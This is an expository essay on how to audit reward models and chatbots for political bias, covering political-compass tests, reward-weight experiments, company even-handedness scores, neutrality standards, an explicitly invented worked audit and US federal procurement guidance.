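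The effects of steering are harder to interpret in a reward model than in a chat model because a reward model returns only a number. Tam could read the steered text and see that some completions had changed more in style than in stance. A researcher could partly make up for the lack of text by running probes for tone and confidence on the steered activations at later layers. If those readings change as much as the political one, a change in the score is ambiguous.

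### A reward with known political weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward with explicit political terms, changed the weights on those terms, and measured the effect on the models trained on that reward.

A language model turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria. One criterion measures how fully an answer develops liberal arguments, and another measures how fully it develops conservative ones. Scoring the two separately distinguishes an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores on 89 criteria. To set the initial weights, the model that was going to be trained ranked answers, using the constitution as its guide.

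To change the political lean, the researchers added a term to this initial reward:

new reward = initial reward + (β_lean / 2) · s · (conservative score − liberal score).

Here s is the standard deviation of the initial reward over the candidate answers to political questions. Suppose one answer scores a point higher than another on conservative argument and a point lower on liberal argument. At β_lean = 1, the new term favours it by one standard deviation, and at β_lean = 3 by three. Negative values favour liberal arguments. (This β_lean is a weight inside the reward, unrelated to the penalty β in RLHF.)

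The team generated 2,000 political questions on 25 topics. They picked the candidate answer with the highest reward for each of 1,000 training questions, then fine-tuned a model on those answers. They repeated this for several values of β_lean, with the same questions and candidates each time, on three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. A separate OpenAI model then judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

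As β_lean rose, all three models gave more conservative answers. This also happened on 200 questions from seven topics excluded from training, including abortion, guns, climate and race. Changing β_lean alone moved the models across a range similar to that of existing chatbots, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the chatbots' range.

Changing β_lean had little influence on how harmful the models' answers were. But increasing the reward for helpfulness made some models more liberal, even though that part of the reward isn't about politics. The shift was clearest in Gemma when its reward strongly favoured conservative arguments.

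This is the best evidence that a political term in a reward carries over to the trained model and to new topics, but it comes from favourable conditions. The researchers used instructions to create candidates that argued more or less strongly for each side, so the reward always had political differences to choose between. If the candidates had all taken similar positions, the same weights would have had much less effect. The models also learned from a fixed set of chosen answers instead of by reinforcement learning, and each setting had one training run.

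The experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models contain such a term. Two existing reward models, one from Skywork and one based on Gemma, ranked political answers more like each other than like the rubric reward, so the rubric reward's initial lean may not be typical either. Gaebler and colleagues released the fitted rewards, so anyone can check whether the liberal and conservative criteria started with equal weights.

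The study also includes a way to test the missing experiment before anyone relies on it. Separately, the researchers took preferences between job recommendations and reversed a growing share of those that went against gender stereotypes. They trained five ordinary reward models on each version of the data. Models fine-tuned on these reward models' choices gave more stereotyped recommendations as the reversed share grew, and the bias spread from jobs to films.

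Researchers could do the same with politics. They could take pairs of equally well-written left-leaning and right-leaning answers, reverse a known share of the labels in favour of one side, and train a reward model on each version. They could then try to recover the differences between these models by steering. If steering can't detect a lean that the researchers created on purpose, a null result on a commercial reward model would be little evidence that the model has no lean.

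## Political tests of finished chatbots and what they say about the reward

Most of the published evidence on AI and politics comes from finished chatbots, because anyone can question a chatbot, while steering a reward model requires its weights. On most tests these chatbots lean left, but that alone doesn't show that the reward models behind them do too. The size of the lean depends heavily on the test, and a chatbot's answers also reflect its base model, its other training and the instructions it runs under.

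### How a political-compass audit works

The Political Compass Test is a free online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns a weighted sum of the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. To audit a chatbot, researchers give it each proposition with the four options, usually tell it to choose one, and score the answers.

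The website does not publish its weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them by submitting 372 random answer sheets and fitting a linear model to the returned coordinates. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one about monopolies affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. Reversing four answers can therefore move a chatbot more than four points on the economic axis.

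### Forced answers and changes of wording

The main objection is that the test creates much of what it measures, because forcing a model to choose an option changes its default behaviour. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had forced the models to choose. When they gave ten chat models the propositions and the four options without that instruction, four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one did so only 76% of the time. Of 100 invalid answers they read, 63 argued for both sides.

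Small differences in wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" each proposition and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. Those scores are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own chart for 2020. But both models that Röttger and colleagues tested this way stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of the lean was much more stable than its size.

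Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and a Mistral model did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. They describe this as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers.

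The economic half of that description rests on very few answers. The published percentages correspond to 4 of 6 economic changes for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. The social half may have little to do with politics. Agreeing counts as authoritarian on most of the social propositions, so a model that becomes less inclined to agree with anything will look more libertarian. By the reconstructed weights, giving the same extreme answer to every proposition moves the social coordinate about 4.4 points from the centre and leaves the economic one at zero. (Debevc and colleagues put a model that always disagrees on the authoritarian side. However, a prompt that made their models more willing to agree also moved them in the authoritarian direction, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

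### How stable the coordinates are

The models in that study date from 2023. Debevc and colleagues tested eight newer ones, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other details for each condition. They recorded the probability of each option instead of collecting one answer per proposition. They also averaged over reversed orders and labels, so a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the option in one position ends up at the centre.

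The larger models still leaned libertarian-left on average. Switching among the 14 languages often shifted a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic coordinate of −2.73, so a shift of that size would still leave it on the economic left.

The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre because its answers were no different from chance. Half of them pointed in the libertarian-left direction, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model. A central score can therefore mean either that a model has balanced views or that its answers don't depend on the content of the propositions.

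When Debevc and colleagues also let the models write an answer before choosing an option, the models' economic scores moved further left, by 0.65 points in ordinary chat and 1.91 points in Qwen's reasoning mode. The comparison had only 12 matching prompts per model, and the smaller shift could be chance. In the earlier study, free text moved the models to the right on economics, so there is no standard correction for estimating a model's position in ordinary conversation from its multiple-choice results.

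*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that different questionnaires agree on the direction of models' leanings. That defense seems right for direction, but the evidence doesn't justify ranking two chatbots whose scores are a point apart.

Measurements of cultural values also depend on the format of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the survey data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

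They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When given four options, none of them neutral, it appeared to value some nationalities more than others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose it every time. This shows that the forced preferences would not appear in a conversation that allows a neutral answer, but not that they were meaningless.

### Simulated votes

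Political scientists usually infer ideology from votes. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor since 2007. They combined these votes with the real votes of 1,327 members of Congress and used W-NOMINATE, a method related to DW-NOMINATE, to place the models and the members on the same two-dimensional map.

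Most of the 42 models lie between the two parties on the main dimension. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models are moderate on partisan issues but very liberal on the second dimension, which they associate with civil rights. However, they also say that the positive end of the second dimension is conservative and that most models lie above the Republicans on it, which contradicts their description of those models as liberal.

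The models' unusual position may have another cause. A short description of a bill tends to make it sound beneficial, and a model might vote for most bills regardless of who proposed them. Few legislators vote that way, so the method could place such a model far from both parties even if it is no more liberal than either. The share of "yes" votes for each party's bills would help show whether this happened. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models furthest to the left, was also the only one whose answers depended heavily on the order of the options.

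The results also depend on the comparison group. When the researchers used 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 voters, every model came out on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. This pattern partly resembles the results for the reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested, which leaned furthest left on climate and not at all on taxes. However, a shared cause in the pretraining data could explain the resemblance just as well as the reward could.

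Aldahoul and colleagues consider the survey results robust because rewording the prompt left most answers the same. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, averaged about 0.7. For a model that gives liberal and conservative answers equally often and never refuses, that means about 14 of the 92 answers (15%) change. This is consistent enough to show which side a model is on, but not to rank models that are close together.

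### Open-ended questions

In 2026 the Washington Post tried a more natural format, putting political questions to six chatbots and recording whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments as 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The share was 50% even for Arya, which the platform Gab markets as conservative, but only 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

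The percentages correspond to about 30 questions per chatbot, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The instructions were also unusual, because they limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic who reran the test on two of the chatbots found that the limit accounted for much of the result:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
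|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions for which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, where most Republicans would probably reject the supposedly right-wing answer.

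When the critic used a stricter measure on the remaining questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still favoured the left-leaning arguments at least slightly, even though most of them presented both sides. Checking only whether an answer presents both sides misses this kind of lean, and a 30-word limit exaggerates it.

The political centre also varies by country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six language models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare counted as left-wing in the American test, but the same position would be unremarkable in Sweden.

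### The companies' own evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political even-handedness, but they score different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
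- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The result is a single score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Strongly charged liberal prompts raised the scores more than strongly charged conservative ones.

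Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both political sides equally. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A grading model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. It separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

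The newest figures are higher. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site also ran its own test on Sonnet and Haiku with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and an outside grader judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. This test is too small to confirm the 99% figure, because even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

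The scores also depend on how the grader interprets even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the Claude grader and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

Neither headline score shows which side a model favors, which is the bigger problem for questions about the reward. Two models can both score 90% even if one writes weaker essays for conservatives and the other for liberals. This kind of evaluation could reveal a lean only if the company also published which side got the better answer in each failed pair.

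### What a chatbot's lean is made of

In the RLHF formula, reward training multiplies the starting odds between two answers, L and R. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can include the other stages too:

log-odds of the chatbot = log-odds of the base model + change from supervised examples + (r(L) − r(R)) / β + change from later training + change from instructions.

Anthropic says that it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit certain character traits, including a wish to sound neither conservative nor liberal. Its system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, also tells Claude to be even-handed. If Claude gives balanced answers, either could be the cause, and a reward model trained on ordinary preferences could still lean to one side. Similarly, The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention behind Grok's exclusively right-leaning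 position on trans rights, but the answers alone don't show whether xAI changed the training or the instructions.

A chatbot's lean can even differ between users of the same model. In an audit reported in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions just before the midterm elections, with its memory of their earlier conversations on and off. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect is small, but it occurred without any change to the base model or the reward model.

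Because only the sum is visible from outside, very different reward models can produce the same chatbot. In these three hypothetical cases β is 1 and the other stages have no effect:

| Base model's left-leaning answers | Reward for left minus reward for right | Chatbot's left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 50% | +1.1 | 75% |
| 90% | −1.1 | 75% |

In the first row the lean comes entirely from the base model. In the last row the reward model favours the right, but not by enough to cancel the base model's lean. A perfect audit of the chatbot would give 75% for every row. Gaebler and colleagues made models lean by adding a political term to the reward, but a model's lean doesn't show that its reward contained such a term.

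### What a model from before the training adds

If researchers have the models from immediately before and immediately after reward training, they can subtract one from the other:

(r(L) − r(R)) / β = log(after(L) / after(R)) − log(before(L) / before(R)).

This is the implicit reward used in the comparison of Llama and Gemma. The sign of the difference in implicit reward between two answers to the same prompt shows which answer the training favoured. The size of the difference is known only relative to β, so a change in log-odds of 1.1 could come from a reward difference of 1.1 with β = 1 or of 0.11 with β = 0.1. If the developer combined several rewards, the calculation recovers their total. If training stopped before reaching the formula's target, the recovered difference describes what the training did, which may not match the reward model's scores.

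The calculation also requires the probabilities of specific answers, while audits usually count how often a model takes each side. Each side includes many possible answers, so the formula becomes

after(left) / after(right) = before(left) / before(right) · M(left) / M(right),

where M is the average of exp(r / β) over the earlier model's answers on that side. M is not the exponential of the average reward. Suppose all left-leaning answers score 0, while half of the right-leaning ones score +2 and the other half −2. The reward gap is zero. But with β = 1, M is 1 for the left and about 3.8 for the right, because training greatly increases the probability of the high-scoring right-leaning answers. A model that started with equal shares would end up giving right-leaning answers 79% of the time.

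The high scores might reflect only good writing. Comparing political shares before and after training therefore can't distinguish a reward for politics from a reward for style, as in case B of the first section's example.

### Base models and chat models

For most open models, the only versions available to compare are the base model and the finished chat model, which differ by much more than the reward. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the two versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the survey questions for voters. The base models were mostly near the political centre, and all three chat models were much closer to strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3.1. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the alignment stage creates or greatly amplifies the lean.

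Their result is evidence that chatbots don't simply repeat the politics of their pretraining data. It doesn't show that the reward is the cause, because the alignment stage also includes supervised examples and, in Llama 3.1's case, involved no reinforcement learning.

The base models' central position is also uncertain. They gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and more than 85% of their usual answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of "Support" and "Oppose". But a model that answers "Support" to almost every proposal would also pass that check, and it would score near the centre if the survey has similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals.

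*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) gives evidence that questionnaires understate the lean of base models. Base models appeared centrist on three political questionnaires but leaned slightly left on three other measures: their similarity to the language of Democratic and Republican legislators, the politics of their policy recommendations, and their sentiment towards public figures. Chat models leaned further left on the questionnaires and on all three other measures. Rozado suggests that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which would hide a lean they already have.

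A reward with no political preference can make such a lean more visible. Suppose a base model gives a left-leaning answer 30% of the time, a right-leaning answer 10% of the time and a vague or balanced answer 60% of the time. The reward model gives 2 points to any answer that takes a clear position and 0 to the rest. With β = 1, training changes the shares as follows:

| Answer | Base model | Reward | Trained model |
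|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 30% | 2 | 62% |
| Right-leaning | 10% | 2 | 21% |
| Vague or balanced | 60% | 0 | 17% |

The reward treats both sides alike, so the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning answers stays at 3 to 1. But the share of left-leaning answers doubles, and the gap between the two shares grows from 20 to about 42 percentage points. An auditor who compared average positions would therefore wrongly conclude that the reward had pushed the model to the left. The ratio is a better guide to the reward than the average position, although style can still distort it.

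A chatbot can also look neutral when its reward model favors one side. If a starting model gives balanced, left-leaning and right-leaning answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 6, 1 and 0 respectively, the trained model will give balanced answers 99% of the time. It would look neutral in almost any open-ended test. If an auditor ruled out balanced answers, as the political compass test does, the model would choose the left-leaning answer 73% of the time.

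## What a convincing audit would have to show

A reward gap is a bias only relative to some standard for what the gap should be, and people disagree about the standard. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate answer is itself a political position and declining to answer favours whichever side is already stronger. But it also argues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. An auditor can therefore measure how far a reward model departs from a stated standard, if they choose the standard before seeing the scores.

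### Four standards and two questions

An auditor could require equal scores for matched statements, scores that follow accuracy, scores that follow public opinion, or equally good help for both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use two questions to separate facts from values: whether climate change is occurring, and whether one favours carbon taxes. The four standards give different verdicts on them:

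| Standard | Is climate change occurring? | Should there be a carbon tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | "Yes" and "no" score the same | The cases for and against score the same |
| Accuracy | "Yes" scores higher | Neither side wins, but factual errors cost points |
| Public opinion | The more common belief scores higher | The more popular side scores higher |
| Equal help | An essay for either answer gets equal effort | An essay for either side gets equal effort |

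Equal scores on a factual question would mean rewarding a false answer as much as a true one. Accuracy can't determine which answer should score higher on a question of values, and many pairs mix the two kinds of question. If the answer opposing a carbon tax also denies that the climate is changing, inaccuracy alone could explain its lower score. A fairer test would use an opposing answer that accepts the science and objects to the tax's cost.

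Public opinion is an odd standard because it varies from place to place. Suppose 60% of people in one country support the tax and 40% in another do. Under the softmax formula used with opinion surveys, the answer in favour should score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher than the answer against in the first country and 0.41 points lower in the second, so one set of scores can't match both. Stray and colleagues also point out that the studies comparing chatbots with polls don't argue that the distribution of opinion is neutral.

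Equal help for both sides of an issue is harder to test in a reward model than in a chatbot, because essays for opposing sides answer different prompts, and each prompt can add its own offset to the scores. The auditor has to measure the score gap between a better and a worse essay within each prompt, then compare the gaps. If a thorough essay beats a cursory one by 3 points when the user wants the case for a carbon tax, but by only 1 point when the user wants the case against, training will push the chatbot to write more thorough essays for the tax than against it.

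Stray and colleagues propose a different standard for value questions, based on whether people on each side of an issue approve of an answer. An answer qualifies only if no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers that qualify, the most neutral is the one for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal.

One study collected ratings from 7,434 Americans on 1,600 answers about 20 issues, using a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 and 0.72. Grok 4.1's were nearly even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on 19 of the 20 issues another type of answer scored higher with one side and no lower with the other. Equal ratings alone are therefore too weak a standard, because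 both sides can be equally dissatisfied with an answer.

Approval also has limits as a standard. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side, and some participants objected to any mention of the opposing view. As a compromise, an audit could sensibly use accuracy as the standard for factual questions and equal scores for equally good answers as the standard for value questions, and report the two separately.

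### Is a left lean inevitable?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Developers pursue harmlessness by discouraging hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Their guidelines omit values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject the expert consensus on climate change or vaccines. Hagendorff cites the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on facts. On this view, the lean predictably results from good training, and removing it would give weight to harmful or false positions.

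Honesty explains less of the lean than it seems to. It predicts a lean on factual disputes, not on questions of value, yet those models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labour unions. An honest model would also have to report some findings that are awkward for the left, such as economists' widespread doubts about rent control.

In the part of his argument about harm, Hagendorff assumes that avoiding harm is a left-wing concern. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies suggesting that both sides judge by harm but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. Liberals tend to divide society into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. If that is right, a rule against harm leans left only when a developer adopts the liberal view of who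 the victims are. Many developers may have done so, in which case Hagendorff would be right that current models lean left but wrong that they have to.

There is also evidence that developers can change the lean without giving up much else. When Gaebler and colleagues altered the political weights in their reward, harmfulness barely changed, and scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some of the trained models scored below their untrained versions. A knowledge test doesn't measure honesty, so these results are stronger evidence against the argument about harm than against the one about truth. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many chatbots' answers more neutral, and that more users trusted the result, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Harrison, 2025).

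If alignment made a left lean unavoidable, we would also expect the lean to appear across different tests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models on two Swiss sources. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters to candidates, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On actual referendum questions, they moved towards two parties of the centre and centre-right, and their agreement with the left fell sharply. The paper suggests that models endorse progressive principles but don't always endorse the policies once costs and counterarguments come up.

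*The Neutral Mask* suggests that forced-choice questions may have created the left lean in earlier studies, but they can't be the whole explanation. Stray and colleagues used open-ended questions adapted from Reddit posts, and the ordinary answers of four of the five chatbots were still more popular with liberals.

Others regard the lean as a defect to correct. Meta, in a statement that Hagendorff quotes, said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it aimed to remove bias from its own. Fisher and colleagues argue for at least some neutrality because it respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and because it is often hard to know which view is best. Hagendorff answers that real neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. This is a good objection to rewarding true and false answers equally, but a much weaker one to treating the two sides of the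 carbon tax debate equally.

An auditor can test part of this dispute. For each matched pair, people from both sides rate the accuracy and harmfulness of the two answers, and the auditor fits

score difference = a + b · (accuracy difference) + c · (harm difference),

with every difference taken as left minus right. Here a is the lead of the left-leaning answer when the raters consider the two equally accurate and equally harmful. If a is close to zero, the gap is the kind that Hagendorff defends, and calling it a defect is a judgement about values. If a is well above zero, the reward model favours the left for some other reason, which could still be style.

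### The evidence each claim needs

Each claim about a reward model's politics needs its own test. The table lists the main requirement for each claim and the study that comes closest to meeting it.

| Claim | What an auditor must show | Closest study, and what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | One side wins more often on realistic prompts and several topics, with style and accuracy controlled | Ghate and colleagues controlled four features of style, but tested cultural values on only 24 questions |
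| Encoding | A probe works on new authors, new topics, members of the same party and texts from outside the US | Kim and colleagues tested news outlets and foreign parties, but not reward models, and gave no results within parties |
| Use | Moving activations along the political axis changes the score more than moving them along control directions | Fein and colleagues removed directions for length and hedging, but not for politics |
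| Consequences | A model trained with the reward shifts more than one trained with a control reward | Gaebler and colleagues did this, but with political terms that they had added themselves |
| Origin | The lean changes with the base model, the preference data or both, when only one of them varies | Christian and colleagues varied the base model, but measured preferences for words rather than policies |

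Much of the material for the first row already exists. Stray and colleagues released 200 prompts, each with one GPT-5.4 answer for each side of the issue. The two sets of answers are well matched in appeal. Liberals rated the liberal answers 0.75 on average and conservatives rated the conservative ones 0.74, while each side rated the other's answers just under 0.5. On every issue, the prompts range from strongly in favour to strongly against, so a reward model's tendency to agree with the user should roughly cancel out. Nobody seems to have run a reward model on these pairs.

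These pairs would still fall short of a full test, because a language model wrote both answers and only about 19 people rated each one. That is enough raters to compare averages but not to certify a single pair. Ideally, liberals and conservatives would each write the case for their own side, and people from both sides would check that each case is accurate and that its supporters would recognise it as their own.

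The auditor should also report each topic separately. In the survey data from Stray and colleagues, people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative axis. A reward model's preference for unions may therefore be poor evidence of its position on other topics. Fulay and colleagues note that what counts as political changes over time and between cultures, so an audit should specify a date and a country as well as a list of topics.

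Finally, the audit should report the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the left-leaning answer higher, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for the choice of topics as well as the number of pairs.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests an open-weight reward model on 400 pairs of answers to real users' questions about values, with 40 pairs on each of five economic and five cultural topics. Liberal and conservative writers write the answers for their own sides, readers from both sides check them, and editors correct factual errors and match each pair for length and confidence. The auditor decides in advance to report economic and cultural topics separately.

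The left-leaning answer wins 248 pairs, or 62%. Pairs on the same topic tend to resemble each other, so a 95% interval based on the ten topic averages runs from 53% to 71%, wider than the 57% to 67% it would be if the pairs were independent. Most of the extra width comes from the difference between cultural and economic topics. The model leans left on culture, where the left-leaning answer wins 74% of pairs, but shows no lean on economics, where that answer wins exactly half. The average reward gap on the cultural pairs is 1.0 points.

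Next, the auditor trains a probe on four of the cultural topics and tests it on the fifth, using writers who were not in the training data. The probe classifies 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 70% for a classifier that uses only word counts. Among conservative writers, the probe's readings correlate at 0.5 with how conservative the writers say they are, and its accuracy on British answers is 80%. The reward model therefore encodes political position on cultural questions. A probe trained the same way on the base model reaches 88%, so preference training added little.

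To test for use, the auditor takes the right-leaning cultural answers and moves their activations leftward at a middle layer, by the average distance between the two sides. For comparison, the auditor repeats this with 200 directions computed from shuffled labels, and with a direction for friendly rather than combative tone, derived from answers about cooking and travel. Here are two ways the test could turn out:

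| Average change in score | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | +0.80 | +0.05 |
| Shuffled labels (middle 95%) | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| Friendly tone | +0.10 | +0.70 |

In result 1, the political direction accounts for 80% of the gap and has far more effect than the controls. This would be good evidence that the score depends on a political axis.

Result 2 would be evidence against a political axis that affects the reward score. The direction predicts an answer's political position very well, but moving along it changes the score no more than moving along a shuffled direction does, while changing the tone makes a large difference. The auditor could confirm this by asking editors to make the right-leaning answers friendlier without changing their position. If the score gap then fell from 1.0 to 0.2, most of the apparent lean would have been a preference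 for friendliness that the original matching did not control for.

Before accepting result 2, the auditor tests the method on a political lean created on purpose. Training a second reward model with some political labels reversed adds 0.5 points to the gap, and steering should account for most of that increase. The auditor also removes the political direction and trains a new probe. If the new probe is still right 85% of the time, the model holds political information in other directions too, and result 2 rules out only the direction the auditor tested.

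Suppose instead that the audit produced result 1. To test whether users would notice, the auditor trains one language model with this reward and another with a corrected reward that has no cultural gap, repeating each run three times. Before training, 55% of the answers that take a side on cultural questions lean left. Afterwards, 72% do with the original reward and 56% with the corrected one. This difference shows that the gap in the reward affects the trained model. But the auditor should also count the answers that take no side, because if they make up 95% of the total, most users will rarely see the lean.

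Finding the origin takes four more reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two preference datasets:

| Left-leaning answer wins on cultural pairs | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 74% | 71% |
| Base model B | 60% | 57% |

Changing the base model moves the result by 14 percentage points, and changing the data moves it by 3. If repeated runs with identical settings also differ by about 3 points, the auditor can attribute much of the lean to base model A but can't tell whether the data matter.

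### Who can run such an audit

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight reward model for lean, encoding and use. The origin test also requires preference data. The leading companies mostly keep their reward models private, and their published tests cover finished chatbots. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, for instance, gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has released the method and the dataset so others can repeat the test, but neither gives access to the reward model.

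Even with partial access, an auditor could measure a lean if the company ran the auditor's matched pairs through its reward model and returned only the scores. Testing whether the model encodes ideology and uses it in scoring requires activations, so the auditor would have to work inside the company or send it code to run.

A company could also publish a reward made of named criteria, like the one Gaebler and colleagues built. When they fitted their reward to Gemma's judgements, they could see that it gave a positive weight to sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user), even though the constitution behind it discourages this, and they corrected the weight. A political criterion would be just as visible, but a political preference could still enter through behaviour that no criterion describes.

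### What the law requires

US rules on politically neutral AI apply to what federal agencies buy and don't require an audit of a reward model. An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 says language models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

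Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, set out how agencies should apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must at least ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the rules. They may also ask what the developer did in post-training to affect factual accuracy, and for the results of bias tests, such as those with paired political prompts.

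The guidance does not mention reward models. An agency could ask about one when it asks about post-training, but Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without the weights or some other access to the activations, an agency could not test whether a reward model encodes or uses a political or ideological axis. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

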